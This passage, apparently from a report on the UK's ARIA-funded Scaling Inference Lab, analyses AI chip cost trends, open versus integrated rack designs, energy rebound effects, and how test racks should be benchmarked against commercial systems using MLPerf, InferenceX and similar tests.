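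Epoch AI estimates that the computing power each dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate uses rated performance and covers only the chips, so it leaves out much of what the lab wants to test.

If something becomes r times cheaper every year, a thousandfold fall takes 3 ÷ log₁₀(r) years:

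| Fall per year | Years to a thousandfold fall | What has been falling at about this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times | 17 | Cost of computing power on paper (Epoch AI) |
| 3 times | 6.3 | Price of a given AI performance, from algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| 10 times | 3 | The same price, all causes, upper estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| 13 times | 2.7 | The same price, all causes (Roodman) |

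ARIA launched Scaling Compute two years and nine months ago. At Roodman's rate, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about a thousandfold since then, without help from ARIA's chips. If the trend in chips continued through 2026, those on sale became only about three times better value over the same period. With a target based on the price of AI performance, ARIA would therefore get credit for other people's software. The lab should instead run the same model on the new rack and on the best commercial one, and compare the costs at the time of the test.

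Software still matters, because a new chip has to benefit from it too. Bramhavar wrote in 2025 that the new hardware should build on advances in algorithms or make new kinds of algorithm possible. Engineers write most improvements for Nvidia's chips first, so a startup that adopts them a year late could lose a threefold advantage, based on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for algorithms.

Delay erodes a new chip's advantage even if the software keeps up. Suppose a startup has a chip that is ten times better value than anything on sale today and needs three years to bring it to market. If commercial chips improve by 49% a year, the advantage will have shrunk to about threefold by launch. A rack every six months is a sensible response, provided the lab compares each one with current products.

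### Open parts or one company's design

On ARIA's page for the lab, Bramhavar describes an industry that pursues top performance through "tighter integration of proprietary (and largely homogeneous) systems". He thinks costs would fall much faster with low-power chips, new kinds of network and software, and open interfaces, which are published specifications that let any company's parts work together.

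Open interfaces would let a startup with better memory sell just the memory, without designing a processor, a network and a rack. Buyers could replace one part without discarding the rest, and could mix chips, using one kind for prefill and another for decode. Suppliers would have to compete on each part separately. Nvidia's pricing leaves room for competition. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's margins are relatively high and that some chips designed for a single company's use offer more performance per dollar. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about two and a half times as much theoretical computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300.

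The TPU shows that a company can save money by avoiding Nvidia's margin, but not that open systems are cheaper, because Google designs it in-house and fits it into its own tightly integrated systems. The comparison also favours Google, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners but what customers pay Nvidia.

The best argument for integration is that it speeds up communication between chips. Large "mixture of experts" models use only some of their weights for each token. The operator spreads the experts, which are groups of weights, over many chips, so each token's data must travel to the right chips and back. SemiAnalysis reports that these models run best on large, closely linked systems such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs.

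A slower network can cancel out much of the gain from improvements elsewhere. In the earlier example of a model split over four chips, if parts from different suppliers took 50 microseconds per exchange instead of 10, each token would take nearly 17 milliseconds instead of a little over 10. Open standards do not have to be slower, but a company that controls both ends of a link can tune it without waiting for others to agree, and customers know whom to call when something breaks.

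Integration also has a good record on cost. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance for the money. Bramhavar must beat that pace, and he has not yet published measurements showing that open racks can.

Low-power racks would save less money than his case might suggest, as the illustrative rack shows, but they would be more valuable where electricity is scarce. An operator with a fixed 40-kilowatt supply could run ten 4-kilowatt racks instead of one 40-kilowatt rack, and would earn ten times as much from the site if the racks were equally fast.

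ARIA quotes AMD and the chip company Tenstorrent supporting the lab. Tenstorrent's chief architect, Wei-Han Lien, says that closed systems cannot be the future of AI infrastructure and that his company is developing an open rack design with ARIA. Both firms compete with Nvidia and would gain if buyers could mix suppliers, so their support is better evidence of commercial interest than of technical merit. According to its developers, the early lesson from TEAS is that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest, which leaves room for both integrated systems and open racks. Integrated systems will probably keep the largest models and the users who most need fast responses for some time, while open racks have a better chance with smaller models and work that can wait.

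### Would cheaper inference use more energy?

If inference becomes cheaper, people will use more of it, and the extra use could outweigh any energy saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. When total energy use rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who observed it with coal.

Recent figures fit the worry. Use of paid tokens rose 79% in November 2026 as prices fell 39%, so total spending rose 8%. Over a longer period, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, even as any given level of performance got cheaper, because developers used the savings to build bigger models that reason for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the computing power of the chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year while performance per dollar improves by 49%, so buyers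 have spent more as chips became better value.

None of this measures energy use or proves that lower prices caused the growth. AI models also became much more useful over these years, and people would have wanted more of them at any price. In the spring SemiAnalysis described demand for tokens as "relatively inelastic", meaning that price had little effect on it. Some of the growth in November came from Tencent's and DeepSeek's Flash models. If these are small models, as their names and low prices suggest, they probably use less electricity per token than average, so 79% more tokens would mean a smaller rise in energy use.

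The size of any rebound also depends on how the saving is made, and the lab's clusters aim at different savings. If all of November's growth in use was a response to lower prices, which is a generous assumption, demand would rise by about 1.2% for each 1% fall in price. In the illustrative rack, a 90% cut in power makes tokens 1.4 times cheaper, so use would grow by about half. Each token would need a tenth of the energy, so total energy use would still fall by about 85%.

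Halving the rack's purchase price, by contrast, raises total energy use by about 60%, because tokens become 1.5 times cheaper and people use about 60% more of them, while each token needs as much energy as before. Cluster 1, which tries to get useful work from older and cheaper GPUs, could raise energy use in the same way, and by more if the older chips need more electricity per token.

The calculations for low-power chips assume that operators can already buy all the electricity they want. Where the grid connection is the limit, an operator who cuts one rack's electricity use by 90% will probably install nine more. The operator then produces ten times as many answers with the same total electricity. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres is growing so fast that any saving is more likely to slow the growth than to reduce the total. ARIA can reasonably promise that efficient racks will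 use less energy per token, but it should not promise that the country will use less electricity.

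## Choosing a technology and building it into a rack

A company applies to have its hardware in the lab through a form on ARIA's website, and CommonAI decides which proposals to accept. ARIA pays to fit the new technology into a rack and test it, while the company makes a matching contribution to developing the technology. Once the rack works, outside users run AI models on it and the lab compares it with systems already on sale. ARIA's short description of this procedure gives no criteria for choosing between proposals.

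### What an applicant can find out

The stated conditions rule out very little. Each rack must contain one unproven technology and involve at least one outside organisation. ARIA does not define "unproven", so a chip that has only run on a laboratory bench might qualify, and so might one that a few customers have already bought. The conditions also set no minimum stage of development, which a research group may need to know first, because a rack may take dozens of identical chips and the group may have only two.

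Bramhavar likes low-power chips, new networks and open interfaces, so applicants have some idea of what the lab wants. They can't tell whether it would reject a good proprietary design for a slightly worse open one.

CommonAI also has little or no public record of choosing between applicants. ARIA itself signed the contracts for the first three clusters, and Lumai, the partner for the fourth, could have come in by either route.

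Who pays is clear enough for a circuit board but less clear for software. Suppose a chip's driver, the program through which a computer controls it, crashes in the rack. If the driver is unfinished, the startup should pay to fix it as part of developing its product. If it crashes only alongside another supplier's network card, the repair looks like integration, which ARIA funds. Engineers may need weeks to find the cause, and Quettaflop's contract lasts only 12 months.

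In June, ARIA also listed Sequrity.AI as a partner that would supply software to optimise the first clusters and help ensure that the lab compared them with the best commercial products. The company appears to be the AI Sequrity in ARIA's spending records, which has a £3.5 million contract. If so, that contract probably pays for lab work too, even though Sequrity.AI has no cluster of its own, and it raises the total for known partner contracts from £10.7 million to £14.2 million. By late November ARIA was listing only CommonAI and each cluster's partner, so Sequrity.AI's present role is unclear.

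### Why a faster part may not make a much faster rack

The lab tests whole racks because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Computer engineers call the rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a part takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose chips spend 30% of their time exchanging data, and a new network makes the exchanges ten times faster. The exchanges now take 3% of the original time and the other work still takes 70%, so the job takes 73% as long and runs 1.37 times faster. Even if the exchanges took no time, the job would run only 1.43 times faster.

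| Share of the time the part takes up | Part becomes 2 times faster | Part becomes 10 times faster | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

This is a useful check on suppliers' claims. Lumai, for example, advertises processing speeds 50 times higher. Even if that figure is accurate, a customer's whole job would run only about 2.4 times faster if the speedup applied to 60% of the work, and about 8.5 times faster if it applied to 90%.

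In the network example, the new equipment would raise the cost of each token if it added more than 37% to the rack's hourly cost. CommonAI could reasonably ask every applicant for three numbers at the start: what share of the time the technology affects, how much faster it makes that share, and how much it adds to the cost of the rack. If the cost per token rose on the applicant's own figures, the proposal would need some other argument in its favour, such as lower power use.

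The formula assumes that the parts of a job happen one after another, but many AI systems exchange data while they calculate. In those systems, a faster network saves no time if the exchange already finishes before the calculations do. The fraction f also changes with the design of the rack, so the same technology can be worth much more in one system than in another.

CommonAI could make a new network look good or bad by choosing how many chips to connect. When the earlier 70-gigabyte model is spread over four chips, reading the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds per token and the exchanges between chips take 1.6. A network ten times faster cuts the total from 10.35 milliseconds to 8.91, making the system 1.16 times as fast. If the model is spread over 16 chips and each exchange takes as long as before, reading takes only 2.19 milliseconds, so the exchanges account for 42% of the time. The same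 new network then makes the system 1.6 times as fast.

### One new thing at a time

Limiting each rack to one unproven technology is sensible because, if the rack performs poorly, that technology is the most likely cause. If a rack with two new parts kept crashing, each supplier could blame the other.

However, the rule fits awkwardly with Bramhavar's plan to combine low-power chips with new networks and software. In the earlier example of a job that is 70% calculation and 30% communication, chips that calculate twice as fast make the job 1.54 times faster, and the tenfold network makes it 1.37 times faster. Together they make it 2.6 times faster, more than the 2.1 times found by multiplying the separate gains, because each improvement removes a bottleneck that limited the other. Two technologies could therefore narrowly fail when tested in separate racks and still be worth buying together.

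The lab could avoid this by keeping a successful technology as a standard part of later racks. ARIA describes the lab as "deliberately iterative", which might mean something like this, but it presents the four clusters as separate tests, each with its own partner.

### What can go wrong during the build

Integration starts with electricity and heat. Nearly all the power a rack draws turns into heat, which the building has to remove. Cooling a 40-kilowatt rack takes about 2.2 cubic metres of air a second, or about 0.6 litres of water, if the air or water warms by 15°C. This is why operators of the densest racks pipe liquid directly to the chips. A desk fan may have cooled a startup's prototype, but in the rack the hardware needs metal cooling plates that fit it, pipes that don't leak onto the neighbouring servers, and a power supply that can cope when every chip starts work at once.

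A design that works well on a small model can have too little memory for a large one. If each new chip holds 8 gigabytes, the 70-gigabyte model needs nine of them for the weights alone, and more for the users' caches. The designers may have planned for a single chip and not considered how it would exchange partial results with eight others.

d-Matrix's *Scaling AI the Right Way* describes a way to avoid some of this work. d-Matrix, an American chip startup, designed an air-cooled rack called SquadRack around servers and network switches that were already on sale. It could do so because it followed PCIe, the usual standard for plugging cards into a computer, and Ethernet, the usual standard for connecting computers. The lab could do much the same for any accelerator that comes on a standard card. A company with a new kind of network has a harder job, because it wants to replace one of the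 ordinary parts that d-Matrix relied on.

Even a chip that works perfectly can be slowed by its software. Besides a driver, it needs a compiler, which translates a model into instructions that the chip can carry out. New models often contain operations that the compiler wasn't built to handle. A common workaround is to send the unsupported step to an ordinary processor and bring the answer back. If each round trip takes 100 microseconds and the model needs one in each of its 80 layers, this adds 8 milliseconds to every token. In the four-chip system, that would raise the time per token from about 10 milliseconds to about 18, which would wipe out the advantage of quite a good chip. Someone then has to write the missing operation, and do similar work for the next model, because a rack that runs only last year's models won't attract many users.

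Faults also become more frequent as chips are added. A prototype chip that crashes once a month may seem reliable on a bench, but a rack that needs 64 of them working at once will stop about every 11 hours. Intermittent faults are the most tedious to trace. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, has covered intermittent failures caused by hardware, by kernels (the small programs that run individual operations on a chip), and by race conditions, in which two processes finish in an unexpected order. An engineer who sees a wrong answer once in ten thousand requests has to work out which of these is the cause, and there are few other users of a new chip to ask.

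A well-funded startup can do all this on its own. Etched, another American chip company, tested its racks in data centres, ran terabytes of realistic traffic through a simulator, and had dozens of engineers live abroad for months to work with its suppliers. It also opened a factory in Taiwan and built a data centre, a test house and a prototyping lab in San Jose. Etched had more than $1 billion in customer contracts to justify the expense. Most of the lab's likely applicants have nothing like that backing, which is the best argument for a shared lab. Etched also reported leading speed and power efficiency from early customer tests before its first racks had shipped, when buyers could have used an independent measurement.

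### Giving the new part its due

If the finished rack produces tokens at half the cost of a commercial one, the reason could be the new technology, but it could also be cheaper servers, a well-chosen batch size or several months of tuning by skilled engineers. Latent Space's topic list for the same episode included ways that better serving software can make a model up to ten times faster. An effect that large could easily mask a 1.37-fold gain from a new network, or be mistaken for one.

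A second test on the same rack, with an ordinary part in place of the new one, would show how much the new part contributes. If the rack with the new part is twice as good as the commercial system, and the rack with the ordinary part is 1.6 times as good, the new part has contributed a factor of 1.25. The rest came from CommonAI's engineering, which is valuable but not a reason to buy the startup's product. The engineers must tune both versions equally well, which takes time and discipline when everyone has spent months on one of them. If a technology can't simply be swapped out, the lab would need a second, conventional rack.

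A buyer can use the promised comparison with commercial products to decide whether they want the whole rack. A startup that sells only memory, or an investor deciding whether to back it, also needs a test of the rack without the startup's memory, and ARIA has not mentioned one.

Outside users come in once the rack is stable enough. They are useful because their demand is uneven. A supplier's demonstration might send prompts of the same length at a steady rate, while a real user might ask a one-line question, paste in a 200-page contract and then send nothing for a while. ARIA has not named any users. CommonAI's members would be an obvious choice, since Mishcon de Reya describes affordable access to computing as one of the benefits of joining. A startup might put up with an experimental machine in return for cheap tokens, though it would be unwise to run anything urgent on it.

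### A home at Kao Data

In October 2026, nearly eight months after the lab's launch, Kao Data (2026), which builds and runs data centres, announced that CommonAI had chosen it to host the lab. In February, IT Brief UK had mentioned "live data centres" without naming them.

The agreement provides for CommonAI to deploy "at least five", most likely meaning the lab's test clusters, according to *CommonAI selects Kao Data to host the UK's Scaling Inference Lab* (2026). If so, the four clusters with partners would leave at least one place for a newcomer. If the five are single racks, they could all belong to one or two clusters, and the agreement would cover much less than five clusters.

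Kao Data's campus in Harlow, Essex, is the most likely site, although this is not confirmed. Kao Data (2026) describes it as home to the country's largest cluster of advanced AI, academic research and life science computing. According to Capacity Media's *Kao Data launches high-density AI data centre with liquid cooling in Harlow*, the newest building, KLON-03, has a capacity of 17.6 megawatts, can take racks of up to 130 kilowatts, and cools some equipment with liquid and the rest with air. Having both kinds of cooling would suit the lab because its racks will have little in common. For example, a rack of older GPUs is unlikely to need the same cooling as one that calculates with light.

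Space could be tight at Harlow, where the cloud company Nebius agreed in June to take 22 megawatts for ten years, more than KLON-03's entire capacity. But five racks for the lab, at the maximum of 130 kilowatts each, would draw only 650 kilowatts, less than 4% of KLON-03's capacity.

Nebius plans to use part of its space to sell inference, so at Harlow the lab would be working beside the kind of business it hopes to supply. A commercial host's staff will also not want a prototype that leaks or trips the power supply, so a startup that satisfies them will learn something about what customers will accept. In late November, ARIA's page on the lab did not mention Kao Data or give a date for installing the first rack.

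### A new rack every six months

In June, ARIA promised a new rack every six months, and in September it contrasted that pace with "waiting years between demonstrations". By late November, ARIA had removed the promise from its page on the lab, though the page still included the phrase "rapid iteration". ARIA gave no explanation, and it may have dropped the schedule or merely shortened the page.

ARIA never specified when the first six months began. If they began with the February launch, the first rack was due at the end of August 2026 and the fifth would be due in August 2028, after the contracts with Quettaflop, Callosum and Oriole have all ended. If they began in June, the first is due this month. It is also unclear whether the lab was supposed to start a rack every six months or finish one. If a typical project takes 24 months, as the contracts with Callosum and Oriole allow, finishing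 one every six months means working on four at once, which would be difficult for such a young organisation.

ARIA's accounts from June, September and November do not report that any cluster is open to users, and they contain no test results. The evidence for each one is as follows:

| Cluster and partner | Contract with ARIA | ARIA's description | Likely state in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
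| 1, Quettaflop AI | June 2026, 12 months | "Is testing" older and cheaper GPUs (September) | Being built, possibly running in part |
| 2, Callosum | March 2026, 24 months | "Explores" combinations of accelerators (September) | Being built |
| 3, Oriole Networks | April 2026, 24 months | Oriole "will stand up" a cluster (June) | Being built |
| 4, Lumai | None in the records to the end of June | Named as a cluster, with Lumai as partner (November) | Announced |

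ARIA's phrase "is testing" could mean that cluster 1 was already running in September, but it could equally describe the cluster's purpose, and the contract was then only 11 weeks old. Cluster 1 is still the most likely to finish first, because it uses GPUs that already exist. The fourth cluster's announcement is headlined *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, but in the text carried by Photonics Online, ARIA "will deploy" the technology.

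The October agreement makes it unlikely that outside users were running models on a finished rack in a commercial data centre by the end of August, though CommonAI may have had equipment working elsewhere before it had a host. A delay of a few months would be normal for a new organisation handling untried hardware, but it would reduce the rack's advantage over commercial alternatives. If commercial chips keep improving at Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year, a rack that would have offered 1.37 times the value for money of its commercial rival if finished on time would offer only 1.12 times as much if it were six months late.

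## Measuring a test rack against systems already on sale

No measured results from the lab's clusters had been published by early December 2026. How useful the first result is will depend on choices CommonAI makes before the test: which commercial system to use for comparison, which model to run on both, how long the prompts are and how quickly each user must get an answer. An engineer could often make a particular rack win through these choices, even if every measurement was accurate.

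### Two racks at £25 an hour

Suppose two racks each cost about £25 an hour to own and run (£25.12, as in the earlier illustration). Rack A makes 20,000 tokens a second when nobody minds how long an answer takes, but only 4,000 when every user must get at least 50 tokens a second. Rack B makes 12,000 and 9,000. Dividing the hourly cost by the millions of tokens produced in an hour gives the cost per million:

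| Rack and requirement | Tokens per second | Millions of tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no speed requirement | 20,000 | 72.0 | £0.35 |
| B, no speed requirement | 12,000 | 43.2 | £0.58 |
| A, 50 a second for every user | 4,000 | 14.4 | £1.74 |
| B, 50 a second for every user | 9,000 | 32.4 | £0.78 |

Rack A costs 40% less per token than rack B for work that can wait, such as summarising a million old documents overnight, but more than twice as much for a voice assistant. Rack A's supplier could truthfully advertise tokens at 35p a million, but the company with the voice assistant would pay five times that.

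Many buyers have both kinds of work. If each rack can switch between the two without losing time, rack B is cheaper overall once about 19% of the tokens have to arrive at 50 a second. A buyer can't work that out from either supplier's best figure.

### Throughput against speed per user

Each rack in the example has two operating points, but a real rack has dozens. Engineers plot them with the speed each user gets on the horizontal axis and the whole system's output on the vertical axis. The curve slopes downwards because larger batches raise total output but slow each user. In one case from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The GPU costs the same per hour either way, so the fast tokens cost about 30 times as much.

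If two racks cost the same per hour and one's curve is higher everywhere, that rack is better. If the curves cross, as those of racks A and B do, which rack is better depends on the buyer.

Speed per user needs a definition too. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* distinguishes between the rate at which tokens arrive once the answer has started and the rate over the whole request, including the wait for the first token. If a user waits two seconds and then receives 300 tokens at 50 a second, the whole request takes eight seconds and the second measure is 37.5 tokens a second. A supplier with slow prefill will prefer the first measure because it leaves out the wait.

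MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, draws the curve for its new test, MLPerf Endpoints, as a series of steps. If someone has measured a system at 30 and at 60 tokens a second per user, a sloping line between the points would suggest a result at 50 that nobody has obtained, and the system might run out of memory there. At 50, the stepped chart shows only the output measured at 60. This is suitably cautious, but it penalises anyone who measured few points.

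Nvidia (2026) used this benchmark in November to compare its new Vera Rubin rack with the older GB300. Both ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and had to average at least 50 tokens a second per user over the whole request:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests handled at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Average tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
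| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per accelerator | 1,294 | 46 |
| Slowest tenth of requests: wait for first token | over 4.7 s | over 2.3 s |

Nvidia advertised an improvement of more than ten times per kilowatt. The two runs show an improvement of 11 times per kilowatt and 28 times per accelerator. The GB300 ran faster than the test required, so it might have served more users at exactly 50 tokens a second, which would narrow the gap. The users who waited longest for their answers to begin waited about twice as long on Vera Rubin as on the GB300. Vera Rubin's figures were still provisional in November, pending review by MLCommons, which had already verified the GB300's.

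Other tests show a much smaller gap between the two products. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Vera Rubin had up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 in September's round of MLPerf Inference, an older benchmark. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the same round, put Vera Rubin's lead at 95%. These figures can all be correct because they come from different models, speed limits and units of comparison.

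The choice matters because the lab measures a test rack against the best comparable system on sale at the time. Under Nvidia's conditions, a test rack that produced five times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 would still produce less than half as many as Vera Rubin.

### What has to match

Both racks should run the same model, preferably at the same numerical precision (the number of bits used to store each weight). The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples used eight bits per weight. At four bits it shrinks to 35 gigabytes, so the chip reads it in 17.5 milliseconds instead of 35, and a single user gets tokens twice as fast on the same hardware. In August, SemiAnalysis' best conventional result for one large model was 256 tokens a second per user at four bits and 136 at eight, though the hardware may also have differed.

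Requiring both racks to run at the same precision would be unfair to some of the lab's partners, because an unusual chip may work only with its own number format. CommonAI could match precision where possible and otherwise let each rack use the format that suits it, provided the answers are equally good.

Somebody then has to check the accuracy of the rack's answers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 commercial services that run six open-weight models. In November, 24 of the services scored measurably worse than Artificial Analysis' own copy of the same model. Providers store weights at lower precision, rewrite software for speed or cap the length of answers, and some introduce bugs. If established companies degrade nearly a quarter of their services, a team with a new chip and an unfinished compiler could easily do the same without noticing.

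A reliable check requires asking each question repeatedly. Artificial Analysis increased the number of times it asked each question in its long-document test from 10 to 25, which narrowed the average margin of error from 4.7 points to 2.6. A lab that asked each question only once could miss a real loss of quality or mistake random variation for one.

Test prompts should be as long as those that users send, and many of these are now very long. The median prompt in SemiAnalysis' test of coding agents is 140,000 tokens, because an agent sends the whole history of its work with every new request. Nearly all of that history is unchanged since the previous request, so in theory a system can reuse over 99% of it from the key-value cache. But the cache takes up memory. At 0.3 gigabytes for a thousand-token letter, as assumed earlier, one of these sessions would need about 42 gigabytes. Newer models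 store the cache more compactly, but a rack that does well on short letters may still have enough memory for very few agents.

Long prompts also make it easy to inflate a throughput figure. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, a supplier who counts both can report nine times as many tokens as one who counts only the answer. Either method is acceptable if it is applied to both racks.

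Power figures should come from a meter at the wall. Suppose the accelerators use 25 of a rack's 40 kilowatts and a new chip cuts their power use by 90%. The accelerators then draw 2.5 kilowatts, but everything else still draws 15, so the rack's total falls to 17.5 kilowatts and its electricity bill by 56%. Nvidia's comparison used provisioned power, the supply set aside for a machine, which may be well above what it draws. *MLPerf Power* (2024) gives engineers a common method, with rules agreed by 20 organisations for measuring anything from a tiny sensor to a cluster that uses megawatts.

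Price is the hardest thing to compare fairly, because a prototype has no market price. A chip made in a batch of fifty costs far more than the same chip made in volume, and the startup's forecast of its future price is based partly on hope. Comparing a purchase price with a rental price would also be unfair, because the rental price includes the owner's profit and often electricity and staff.

CommonAI could avoid guessing the new rack's price by reporting the highest price at which it would still match the commercial rack's cost per token. The illustrative £600,000 rack makes 20,000 tokens a second and uses £8 of electricity an hour. A new rack with the same life and power use that made 30,000 tokens of equal quality a second could cost up to about £1.04 million before its tokens became more expensive than the commercial rack's. A buyer can compare that figure with the startup's quotation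 once the startup gives one.

The calculation should also assume that both racks are busy for the same share of the day, and subtract the time each is down. The 64-chip rack in the earlier example, which stopped every 11 hours, would lose about 8% of its output if each restart took an hour. A short benchmark would probably miss this loss, but weeks of use by outsiders would reveal it, which is a good reason for the lab to have outside users.

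Finally, the commercial rack needs current software. According to Nvidia, new software alone made some of its systems up to 1.6 times faster between April's MLPerf round and September's. A test rack that was 1.5 times as good as a commercial one in April could therefore have fallen behind by September. CommonAI's engineers would have to tune the commercial rack as carefully as their own, or use a published result from someone who had.

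### MLPerf, where suppliers test themselves

For MLPerf Inference, MLCommons specifies a model, a set of questions and an accuracy target. Companies run the test on their own hardware and send in the results. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the Closed division must use the reference model, so their systems can be compared directly. In the Open division, they may retrain the model or choose another.

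There are usually separate tests for different speed requirements. In an offline test, the system can process the questions in any order and at any pace, while server and interactive tests limit how long users wait. MLCommons (2026) added an interactive test for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in the April round. Nvidia reported about 2.5 million tokens a second on that model in the offline test, 1.6 million in the server test and 250,000 in the interactive test. The systems may not all have been the same size, so the stricter time limits may not explain all of the tenfold drop.

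The September round, version 6.1, had a record 30 entrants, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). It added a test in which several models together search a collection of documents and write an answer. This test comes closer to the lab's idea of testing a whole system, since a faster chip speeds up only the steps that run on it.

AMD came top on DeepSeek-R1 in September with a cluster of 512 GPUs. Nvidia's largest entry used 288, so AMD's first place is weak evidence about which GPU is better. AMD had not entered that test in April, but said it intended to do so later, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Google left its current chip out of the April round. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* judged the April results only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel had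 chosen different models, scenarios and system sizes. Companies choose which tests to enter, and presumably they seldom enter one they expect to lose.

MLCommons' release on the September round had no prices or energy figures, so a buyer has to add both to work out the cost per token. Entrants also tune their software for the test far more thoroughly than most customers could.

MLPerf accepts experimental systems in a category called Research, Development, or Internal, alongside its categories for systems already on sale and those due by the next round. A finished rack from the lab would fit there even if its partner had nothing to sell. MLPerf's rules cover compliance tests and the source code others need to repeat a result, and a review committee oversees publication. This outside review would be useful to a young organisation that is judging its own work.

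MLPerf Endpoints, the newer benchmark in Nvidia's comparison, may suit the lab better. The test program sends requests to a web address and times the replies, so it works the same way whether the hardware computes with electricity or light. In Nvidia's runs, the benchmark also checked the model's answers against reference values. Companies can submit results at any time instead of waiting for one of two rounds a year, which would help a lab whose racks are finished at irregular times.

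Readers still have to check which figures MLCommons has verified. In July the cloud company CoreWeave reported an MLCommons-verified speed of 441,740 tokens a second for a whole system running DeepSeek-R1. Alongside it, CoreWeave gave an unverified figure of 6,496 tokens a second per GPU.

### InferenceX and its coding agents

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, runs InferenceX itself instead of relying on suppliers' submissions. Every combination of chip, model and software has a public script, so anyone with the same equipment can repeat the test. An automated system runs the script on the real hardware, streams the log and links each point on the final chart to the run that produced it. SemiAnalysis used to run every test nightly, but there are now too many combinations, so it repeats a test when something in it changes.

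The original tests use prompts and answers of fixed length, such as an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. In August, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) announced a workload based on coding agents, which it says now dominate the traffic of commercial inference services.

AgentX replays recorded sessions, keeping the lengths, the pauses and the amount of repeated text but replacing the words with invented ones to protect the people who wrote them. In each session, a main conversation sends a request, pauses for as long as the original did, sometimes starts several helper conversations, and resumes when they finish. AgentX runs a chosen number of these sessions at once for at least 15 minutes, and for 30 by default. It also makes the model write each answer to a set length, even if it would have stopped sooner.

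This gives every system the same amount of work, but it means AgentX can't measure the quality of the answers, so a chip that produced wrong answers at the same speed would score just as well. InferenceX attaches separate evaluation samples to its runs, and the lab would need something similar.

InferenceX goes further than MLPerf Inference on cost, estimating the cost per million tokens for a large company that owns its chips and for one that rents them. It also reports the energy used per token. The power readings for its runs come from the chips, so they are a poor substitute for a wall meter when testing a new network or cooling system.

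One of this summer's results should worry anyone developing a chip for fast decode. TileRT is software that keeps a model's whole decode step running on the GPU, instead of launching thousands of small programs one after another. On eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, it gave a single user 340 tokens a second, three times the best previous result at the same precision, which came from the newer B300. Its serious drawback is that it serves only one user at a time. It processed about 160 tokens a second per GPU, counting prompts and answers, while a GB300 system running ordinary software processed about 240 per GPU and gave each user 154 tokens a second. TileRT also supports very few models. Even so, a startup whose chip was twice as fast as ordinary GPUs for one user in July would have been well behind them in August.

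SemiAnalysis adds new accelerators "as they become available", and its list now includes chips from OpenAI and Google as well as Nvidia and AMD. A prototype that exists only in Essex might have to wait for a place on the public chart, but CommonAI could run the free AgentX program on any rack that accepts requests in the usual format. Nvidia maintains the underlying test software, but the code is public, so a partner worried about bias can inspect it.

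### Artificial Analysis counts users

Artificial Analysis, best known for comparing AI models, also tests single servers, racks and clusters. Its *AI Hardware Benchmarking & Performance Analysis* describes the current test, AA-AgentPerf, which uses recorded coding-agent sessions of up to 200 turns and more than 100,000 tokens.

The result is the largest number of users a system can serve at each target speed. Artificial Analysis divides this by the number of accelerators, the kilowatts, the hourly cost or the number of racks. This may be the most useful kind of result for the lab, because a hospital or a bank knows roughly how many staff it has and how fast they need replies, but not how many tokens they will use. The test also allows the techniques that commercial services rely on, such as reusing the cache and running prefill and decode on separate chips. A startup whose software can't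 do these things yet will score worse, and it would be at the same disadvantage with a real customer.

The test covers only coding agents, so it would be a poor guide to a rack meant for short questions or overnight work. It is also less clear than with MLPerf whether a prototype can enter. A prototype with no market price could still be measured per kilowatt or per rack, but not reliably per dollar.

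### What ARIA has promised about results

ARIA calls the lab an "open testbed" but does not specify whether "open" means that outsiders may apply, that the parts follow published standards or that everyone will see the results. As its Scaling Compute programme developed, ARIA also introduced "continuous benchmarking" against "a fast-moving commercial baseline". That is the right policy when software alone can improve the baseline by half in a few months. The ARIA-funded TEAS benchmark could supply much of that baseline.

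ARIA has not named an outside body to check the lab's measurements. Sequrity.AI was to help with the comparisons, but its current role is unclear. That leaves CommonAI and the partners, who will know the equipment better than any outsider but also want it to perform well.

ARIA also didn't promise in September to publish failures. It wrote of generating "the evidence needed to progress" new technologies, a phrase that fits a rack that performs well more easily than one that fails. If the lab tries eight settings on each of five racks and publishes only the best figure from each, readers will see five encouraging numbers and won't be able to tell how many came from a lucky choice of setting. A startup would also benefit from knowing that a similar idea had already failed after two years and several million pounds of work.

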